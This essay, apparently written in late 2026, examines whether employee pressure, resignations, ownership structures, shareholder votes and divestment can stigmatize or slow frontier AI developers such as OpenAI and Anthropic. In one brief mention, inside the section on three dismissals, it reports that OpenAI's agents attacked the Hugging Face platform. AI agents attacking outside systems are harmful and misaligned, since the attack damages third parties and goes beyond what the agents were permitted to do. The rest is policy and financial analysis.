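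This is one of the clearest cases of employees making a technology company give up work it wanted. But Google, like the component makers that signed the landmine pledge, gave up something it could afford to lose. The contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, though Google had hoped it would grow, and the company's annual revenue was well over $100 billion. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

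In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons and surveillance, Google removed it, citing global competition for leadership in AI. The company had also become less tolerant of employee protests. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

### Two letters in 2026

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, nearly 1,000 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter asking their companies not to let the Pentagon use their AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Futurism. This was a smaller request than in 2018, when Google employees wanted the company to drop a Pentagon contract altogether. The amendment to OpenAI's contract partly met the surveillance demand but not the weapons demand, and the letter was one of several pressures on the company.

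The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July dealt more directly with the race to superintelligence. In it, employees of the biggest AI companies urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, as reported in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and the total later reached 1,386. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed.

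OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Their support makes it more useful to legislators, who can quote the industry's own request, but it also suggests that the letter did little to shame them. It asks the government to slow everyone down and doesn't accuse any employer of wrongdoing, so an executive could agree with it and keep training models until a law passed. The signatories could also keep working, and most of them apparently did.

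### Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly (Sharma and Monalisa, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*). He also accused the industry of failing to internalize the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

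Researchers had quit AI developers with similar warnings before, but this time important employees who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed, a difference Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Two days later, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

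Later that month, David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, also quit. He then wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Coxon's resignation probably set back his employer's technical work more than a safety researcher's would have, because pretraining is how a developer makes its next model more capable. A safety researcher who leaves may do more damage to a company's reputation, but the company can keep training models, perhaps with fewer objections. This weakens the hope that resignations will slow the race, since safety researchers are presumably among the most likely to resign over safety.

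### Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. By May 2026 the couple had paid half, and employees were complaining to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. At a tense meeting that month, employees pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

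OpenAI responded on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that the company has given nothing to such groups, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The post pleased some employees, one of whom noted that they could now show it to congressional staff. But a month earlier, the head of an organization affiliated with Leading the Future had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company paid for any of it.

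*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival group that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given.

The employees' complaints inside the company worked better. On 30 September the *New York Times* reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support from the super PAC after an intense backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

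Two days later, the news site Semafor published Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which draws on messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. According to a summary in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees warned in these messages that Brockman's involvement was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic. Management acknowledged the reputational harm, and Brockman regretted that the group's activities had reflected badly on the company.

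Outsiders were also criticizing the donation, and QuitGPT had demanded for months that OpenAI's executives stop funding such groups. Still, the messages are better evidence than most campaigns have, because they show employees threatening a specific loss and the president giving way. But OpenAI gave up little, since the money was Brockman's, the group kept the first $25 million, and the congressional elections it was formed to influence were less than five weeks away.

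Employees also claim some credit for changing OpenAI's policies. After they expressed disappointment that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. It later backed independent audits in California. On 9 September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy is driven by how quickly its technology is advancing. Her other sources point to political backlash and safety incidents, which had convinced executives that some regulation was coming anyway. One source close to the Trump administration nonetheless complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

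### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the case partly concerned work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The three researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

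Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He says he tried to follow rules that the company was still writing. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable to humans, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

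OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had not fired anyone for raising concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The BBC also understood that safety concerns were not the reason, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, finds the stated reasons weak. He notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they differed for each person although all three meetings took place at 2pm. Wiblin isn't neutral, since he wants more employees to criticize their employers, but OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was and outsiders can't check its account.

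The dismissals can frighten other employees whichever account is true. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning former colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next, without being told why". The dismissals also show that being hard to replace gives employees only limited protection, since OpenAI was willing to lose three experienced safety researchers while legislators and the press were watching it closely.

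### Shares and rival employers

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares, and those who leave early usually forfeit any they have not yet earned. The most sought-after researchers are harder to keep this way because their perks, according to Curi, include favourable schedules for earning shares. Employees who stay have a reason not to want their company to slow down, since that could reduce the value of their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after press reports.

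Employees who leave often join another developer, as Coxon did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic. If 20 researchers quit one company and 18 join its competitors, the industry loses only two. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and built another frontier developer.

### Are employees ashamed or bargaining?

Most employee pressure in 2026 was bargaining by people who would stay if the company met their terms, rather than by people who found the work itself shameful and would leave regardless. Employees wanted Brockman to stop donating, the Pentagon contract to have limits, and the government to slow down all the companies. The warning that talent would go to Anthropic depended on Anthropic being a respectable place to work, so it concerned OpenAI's reputation compared with a rival's, not a stigma on AI companies in general, which would have discredited both.

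Coxon comes closer to stigma because he condemned both of his employers and the industry. CBS News mentions other safety researchers who resigned because they did not want to contribute to AI's risks. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a few people inside the companies who go further than asking for a slower pace and think developers should stop building more powerful models immediately.

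Shame can also strengthen the bargaining. Wiblin thinks companies give way partly because they fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. On this view, companies make concessions to prevent stigma. Those concessions would help campaigners who want safer conduct, but they also make it easier for uneasy researchers to stay.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that employees bargain in a more organized way. American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognized union. A company could not fire them for striking over staffing on a safety team, for example, though it could hire replacements. The danger that AI will destroy the world probably wouldn't count as a working condition, because it threatens everyone else just as much. The essay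 argues that researchers could strike over it anyway, since firing dozens of them at once would hurt the company badly.

Organized employees might also be able to prevent a race between companies that executives can't. If OpenAI wanted to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor because it feared Anthropic would do so first, employees at both companies could agree to refuse, and neither company would have to worry about the other. Competition law is generally stricter about agreements between companies than between unions, although this agreement might be on the border of legality, according to Astral Codex Ten. Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build such a model. Researchers may also have little time to organize, because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, by the blog's estimate.

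### Whether the job has become harder to defend

If working for a frontier developer had become disgraceful, good candidates would turn down offers for that reason, and developers would have to pay more than other employers for the same skills. Very high pay doesn't prove that this stigma exists, because developers are bidding against each other for the same few people. The warnings about losing staff to Anthropic suggest that researchers care which developer they work for, but not that they are embarrassed to work for a frontier developer at all.

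The protests of early 2026 targeted companies. About fifty people from QuitGPT demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters in March, and hundreds marched in London's King's Cross, where OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have offices. The protesters Futurism quotes complained about surveillance, electricity bills and the destruction of art and journalism, and none of them blamed individual researchers. In an AP-NORC poll, almost two thirds of Americans said AI is developing too quickly, an opinion about the technology rather than the people who build it.

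Even the researchers OpenAI fired did not treat their old jobs as shameful. Balesni, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, signed a letter in which the three of them said they were "immensely proud" to have been part of the team. Korbak and colleagues ended the letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees had used in 2023 while fighting to bring Altman back.

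## Who owns the leading AI developers

Investors can divest only from companies whose shares they own, and at the start of 2026 few people outside the AI industry and its financiers owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Then SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, went public in June, followed by Anthropic on 19 November.

The table also includes Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models.

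| Developer | Main owners | Who controls it | Listing, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, about 26% (October 2025); employees; investors including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia | The foundation, which appoints the board | Private; plans to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.7%, and Google, 13.7% (November 2026); founders, employees, investment funds and the public | A trust elects four of the seven directors; the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters | Listed in November 2026 |
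| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, 100% (since 2014) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes (2025) | Alphabet has been listed since 2004 |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta, 100% | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of Meta's votes (2025) | Meta has been listed since 2012 |
| xAI | SpaceX, 100% (since February 2026) | Elon Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes (2026) | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |
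| Safe Superintelligence | Founders, employees and venture capital firms, with smaller stakes for Alphabet and Nvidia (April 2025) | Sutskever runs it; its voting terms are not public | Private |
| Zhipu | Founders, Chinese technology companies and funds owned by Chinese cities (2025) | Its founders, under Chinese government supervision | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |

The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be out of date. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s Massive $852 Billion IPO Ambition Turns Up the Heat* (2026) still gave that figure in May, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 23%.

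Foreign disapproval may matter little to a company with support at home. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and a year later the company still raised more than $500 million in Hong Kong.

### What a listing opens up

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its finances and risks and keep reporting on them afterwards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) draws on Anthropic's filings to report that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Campaigners can see from these figures how heavily Anthropic depends on its suppliers.

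The filings also describe the company's strategy. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing, that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Campaigners can quote such passages from the filings, but a prospectus edited by lawyers is unlikely to be as damaging as the tobacco companies' private memos.

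OpenAI has disclosed much less. It filed confidentially for a listing in June (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). It doesn't have to publish the filing until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

A stock market listing also lets outside shareholders put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. A large vote against management is still embarrassing, and campaigners can use the meeting to question executives in front of the press.

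The third change works against divestment. Index funds hold every company in a published list, so they have to buy a company's shares when it joins the list, whatever their managers think of superintelligence. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days. Fund managers who pick shares themselves are also under pressure to buy. Ann Lipton, a law professor, says in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* that a fund without SpaceX would appear to underperform whenever the shares soared.

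Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Millions of savers may soon own a small stake in Anthropic, many without having chosen it. They will be able to ask their pension funds to sell, but they will also profit if the company does well.

### What the founders keep closed

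Public shareholders in Anthropic cannot win a vote that its founders oppose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals and on the election of a minority of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes, and employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

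The founders' majority can end if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days in a row. That starts a 450-day transition, after which the Class F share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Outsiders would still find it hard to take over. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of them each year.

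SpaceX leaves shareholders fewer options. Musk owned 42.5% of the company before it listed but held over 80% of the votes, through shares with ten votes each. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes the company's warning that only holders of those shares can remove him. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury trial and to class actions, in which many investors sue together. Under a Texas rule, they need $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to put a proposal to a vote. Most individuals can't meet that threshold, but a church pension fund probably could. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders need 3% of the company, worth about $50 billion at the listing price, with no lower dollar alternative.

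These provisions differ more in purpose than in effect. Anthropic says it wants to put its mission ahead of profit when the two conflict, and on the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If most investors preferred faster growth to more safety testing, the founders could use their votes to protect the testing. They could also use them to go ahead with building superintelligence when shareholders wanted to stop it.

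### How shareholders voted on AI

Shareholders of the large technology companies have been voting on AI for several years. In 2026 the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. None of the proposals below asked a company to stop or slow its development of AI. The Alphabet figures come from two entries in a database run by PRI, a network of responsible investors, one of which is titled *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The Meta figures come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

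| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, apparently 2025 | An independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
| Alphabet, apparently 2025 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data in its AI | 12.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on its oversight of AI data use | 10.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on how it will meet its climate goals despite AI's demand for energy | 6.9% |

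These percentages understate support for the proposals among other shareholders, because the founders cast most of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that a proposal to give every share one vote, which received 31%, would have received 96% without the ten-vote shares. This implies that other shareholders cast only about a third of the votes. If the same was true a year earlier, and the founders opposed the two AI proposals, roughly 40% of the other votes supported them. Since Zuckerberg has 60% of the votes at Meta, at least a quarter of the other votes there probably favoured the report on AI data.

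Those are sizeable minorities, but AI proposals have also failed at Amazon and Microsoft, where every share carries one vote. Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals in 2025, including one on the company's AI practices, according to GeekWire. Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* reports that they again passed none in 2026, when one proposal concerned data centres. Microsoft's shareholders rejected every outside proposal in December 2025, including some about AI. Founder control makes these campaigns look weaker than they are, but they would have lost even without it.

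The timing was also bad, because environmental and social proposals received considerably less support across the American market in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Shareholders may have reason to regret some of those votes. Only 3.4% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting supported a proposal to link executives' pay to child safety. In August, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

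### Owners who can't sell, or don't want to

A university that objects to OpenAI probably has no stake in it to sell, unless it invests in a venture capital fund that holds OpenAI shares. It can promise never to buy any, but it gives up nothing by doing so until OpenAI lists. The listing has already slipped, and in August OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff that it would happen in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Sam Altman has told staff that the faster AI seems likely to start improving itself, the more advantageous a delay could be, according to *OpenAI IPO* (Asianet Newsable). OpenAI might therefore stay private just when campaigners most want to put pressure on it through its shareholders.

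Most of Anthropic's existing owners have agreed not to sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, into May 2027, and the founders and larger holders have agreed to wait up to a year. If stigma led a fund to decide in December 2026 to divest, it could announce the decision but might be unable to sell for months.

Campaigners can't always find out who the owners are, either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus does not name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling shares in the offering. It cites press reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion and that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' stake had grown to more than $14 billion. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, is also an investor. Other investors have little reason to feel embarrassed about owning part of a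 frontier developer when someone so close to the campaign to stigmatize superintelligence does too.

Several governments have invested too. Abu Dhabi's MGX has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's QIA into Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's other state investor, Temasek, joined a funding round for Anthropic in early 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), invested in xAI shortly before its merger with SpaceX. Small, rich countries that can't build frontier models themselves have strategic reasons to invest in these companies. They want access to the technology, data centres at home and goodwill in Washington, so a somewhat lower return might not persuade them to sell, and the Gulf monarchies also don't have to worry about voters.

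But companies with state owners can still respond to reputational pressure. Temasek owns about half of Singapore Technologies Engineering, which announced its exit from cluster munitions after questions from investors. The company had little business to lose by leaving, though, while these governments expect AI to shape their economies for decades.

### Developers inside larger companies

Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising profits. The company earned about $100 billion in 2024 and spent $62 billion of that buying back shares. Divestment would barely hurt it, because if its share price fell, the same money would buy back more shares. A long slump would still annoy employees, who receive part of their pay in shares. Alphabet has also started to borrow more for data centres, which gives bond investors some influence. But it could keep funding DeepMind for years even if investors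 stopped buying its shares and bonds, whereas OpenAI needs a steady supply of new money.

The largest technology companies also make up so much of the market that excluding them is costly. By late 2025 seven of them accounted for about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Norway suspended its ethical exclusions rather than risk having to sell such shares.

Selling only the specialist AI companies would be cheaper, but investors who kept Amazon or Alphabet shares would still indirectly own part of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about 5% of Amazon's market value just before the listing, and Google's stake at just under 4% of Alphabet's. Someone with $1,000 in Amazon shares therefore owned about $50 of Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange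 for more Anthropic shares, which would raise the figure to about $90.

Large companies with many businesses may attract less blame. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 and found that arms makers attracted less public disapproval when they also belonged to other categories, an effect he calls "stigma dilution". When a company makes both missiles and airliners, the airliners draw some attention away from the missiles, and people judge the company more neutrally. The effect depends on which categories people are paying attention to, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that abruptly.

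If the same is true of AI, Alphabet should attract less disapproval than OpenAI for building the same system, because most people know it for search, maps and videos. QuitGPT's boycott of OpenAI fits this pattern because it sent users to Google's Gemini, although the group had other reasons for targeting OpenAI. SpaceX's rocket business should likewise draw attention away from its chatbot, but Anthropic has hardly any business other than AI.

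Dilution may not last, though. A disaster that made people think of Alphabet mainly as an AI company would weaken its protection, much as the 2001 attacks changed how people saw arms makers. Some companies' other businesses also give them little protection. Meta's social media business, for example, may not improve its image after the company's settlement over children's safety. Vergne measured how much disapproval companies received but not whether it changed what they made, so dilution might matter less than it seems if even concentrated stigma would have achieved nothing.

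### A few people and companies to persuade

Concentrated ownership also means that campaigners have fewer people to persuade. A majority of Anthropic's co-founders directs the Class F share, so four people can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. At Alphabet two people have that power, and at Meta and SpaceX only one. A campaign that changed Zuckerberg's mind would achieve more than one that convinced every other shareholder in Meta. But these people have spent years and fortunes on AI, and other shareholders can't outvote them if they refuse to change course.

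Anthropic's trustees might be more open to persuasion because they have no shares to lose. They can replace a majority of the board, so if they came to see the race to superintelligence as shameful, they could appoint directors who agreed. Thezvi is doubtful because he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

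Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models while selling AI of their own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Their shares carry no votes, but they have leverage as suppliers because Anthropic needs an enormous number of chips to train a frontier model. Amazon has a consumer brand to protect, as Motorola did when it renounced landmine parts. But dropping Anthropic would damage an investment worth more than $100 billion and hand a major customer to Amazon's competitors. Amazon could more easily keep supplying Anthropic and insist on certain safety tests, which might make the work safer but would also make it look more respectable.

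The banks that arrange listings are another small group. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering, and OpenAI chose the same two to help prepare its own. Both banks care about their reputations, but 22 banks took part in Anthropic's offering, so others would probably be willing to replace them if they withdrew.

Pressure on a large investor would matter most while a private company is raising money. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Their hesitation may have had nothing to do with stigma, and the lower valuation was still almost 50% above March's. But if a fund that had planned to invest $5 billion publicly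 refused on moral grounds, OpenAI would have to raise a quarter of the money from other investors, who already had doubts about the price.

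## Whether warnings about superintelligence attract money

Campaigners who want investors to feel uneasy about funding OpenAI or Anthropic might start by telling them how dangerous superintelligence could be. Some critics of the AI industry think this backfires, because anyone who warns that a machine might take over the world is also claiming that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Investors expect to profit from powerful technology, and governments expect it to give them an advantage over their rivals. The warning would then attract capital, talented staff and state support, which would help companies build the dangerous machine sooner.

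### How a warning can work as an advertisement

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, used the term "criti-hype" for a version of this problem, in which critics accept an industry's claims about its products but turn the promises into threats. Such criticism brings the critic attention and gives the company free confirmation that its product works. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Vinsel added in 2024 that academics who publicly deplore technology's harms often study the newest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which have hardly hurt anyone.

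Criti-hype doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but other critics accuse AI companies of spreading fear on purpose. Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that the companies talk about the apocalypse because it helps them sell. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat promises of paradise and predictions of doom as two forms of the same hype.

An investor can believe that AI might kill everyone and still have a financial reason to invest in an AI developer. Suppose he thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, and that otherwise $100 invested in the developer will grow to $200 and $100 invested in a supermarket chain will grow to $120. Extinction would make both investments worthless, so the risk lowers their expected values by the same proportion, to $180 and $108, and the developer remains the better investment. A selfish investor who thinks his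 own money won't change the risk can therefore ignore the danger and act on the claim that AI will be powerful. Smaller dangers do count against the developer, because a lawsuit or a ban would hurt it but not the supermarket chain.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that talk about the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI. Nvidia sells chips to the companies seeking that investment, so he would have little reason to complain if the talk were good for business, although he may also fear that it leads to regulation.

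Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the suspicion that he uses warnings of danger as advertising. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), he said on the day the company listed that it discusses the risks because it thinks they are avoidable. He may well be sincere, but a warning can attract investors just as easily whether or not the speaker means it.

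### People who believed the warnings and built AI

The best evidence for the advertising argument comes from the developers' early history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone, according to TIME (2023). On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

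The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reads the remark as a counterattack, since Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise. But there is other evidence for the part about DeepMind. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Sebastian Mallaby, who has chronicled the founders, told Yascha Mounk that two of them, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a lecture on AI safety. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's AGI safety team, according to TIME's profile of him. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has said that his fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up owning about 1% of the company.

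OpenAI's founders left a more detailed record. In the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that it needn't be malicious, just as people don't hate the bacteria they wash off their hands. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, whose staff would be paid like start-up employees if it succeeded.

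*OpenAI email archives* collects these emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk was already worried, and he has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. According to a reader's summary in the same collection, when the founders planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them it was too little and promised to help bring the total to $1 billion.

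Fear of AI clearly helped OpenAI find a backer. But Altman argued to Musk that somebody would build the technology anyway, so careful people should get there first, and that argument did not depend on profit. He was still making it in 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. That summer, Hagy (2023) observed, Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligent one. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, also quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

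Altman had no AI company when he wrote the blog post, so the record doesn't support the cruder claim that he invented the danger to sell a product. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 he also planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But he did think about publicity. Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces a June 2015 message in which he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

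It is hard to know how much later AI would have arrived without the warnings. In the forum discussion *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, one participant thought that OpenAI had sped up progress, but doubted that fear of doom had had many other effects that large. Another thought that market forces would have produced AGI eventually anyway. Even if that is true, a few more years could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

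The early cases are also weaker evidence about today's investors than they seem. When DeepMind was looking for its first funding, most investors had never considered that AGI might be possible and dangerous, so anyone who argued this was telling them something new. Investors in 2026 can judge AI companies by their sales figures.

### Warnings and money in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic presented a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as dangerous because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety rules. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. According to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if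 developers used the time to work on safety.

| 2026 | Warning or precaution | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March | | OpenAI raises $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion |
| April | Anthropic presents Mythos Preview as dangerous | |
| May | | Private investors value Anthropic at $965 billion |
| July | | Anthropic's revenue run rate reaches $65 billion |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" | |
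| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI seeks $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more |
| October | Anthropic's registration statement warns of existential risks | Anthropic's run rate reaches $81 billion |
| November | Amodei warns of "very real risks" at the listing | Anthropic lists at about $1.5 trillion |
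| December | | OpenAI seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the May valuation. The run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026).

Anthropic's registration statement devotes 93 pages to risks, including existential ones. This is weak evidence that the warnings are marketing, because investors can sue a company that hides serious risks. At most, it shows that investors who could read about existential risk still wanted the shares.

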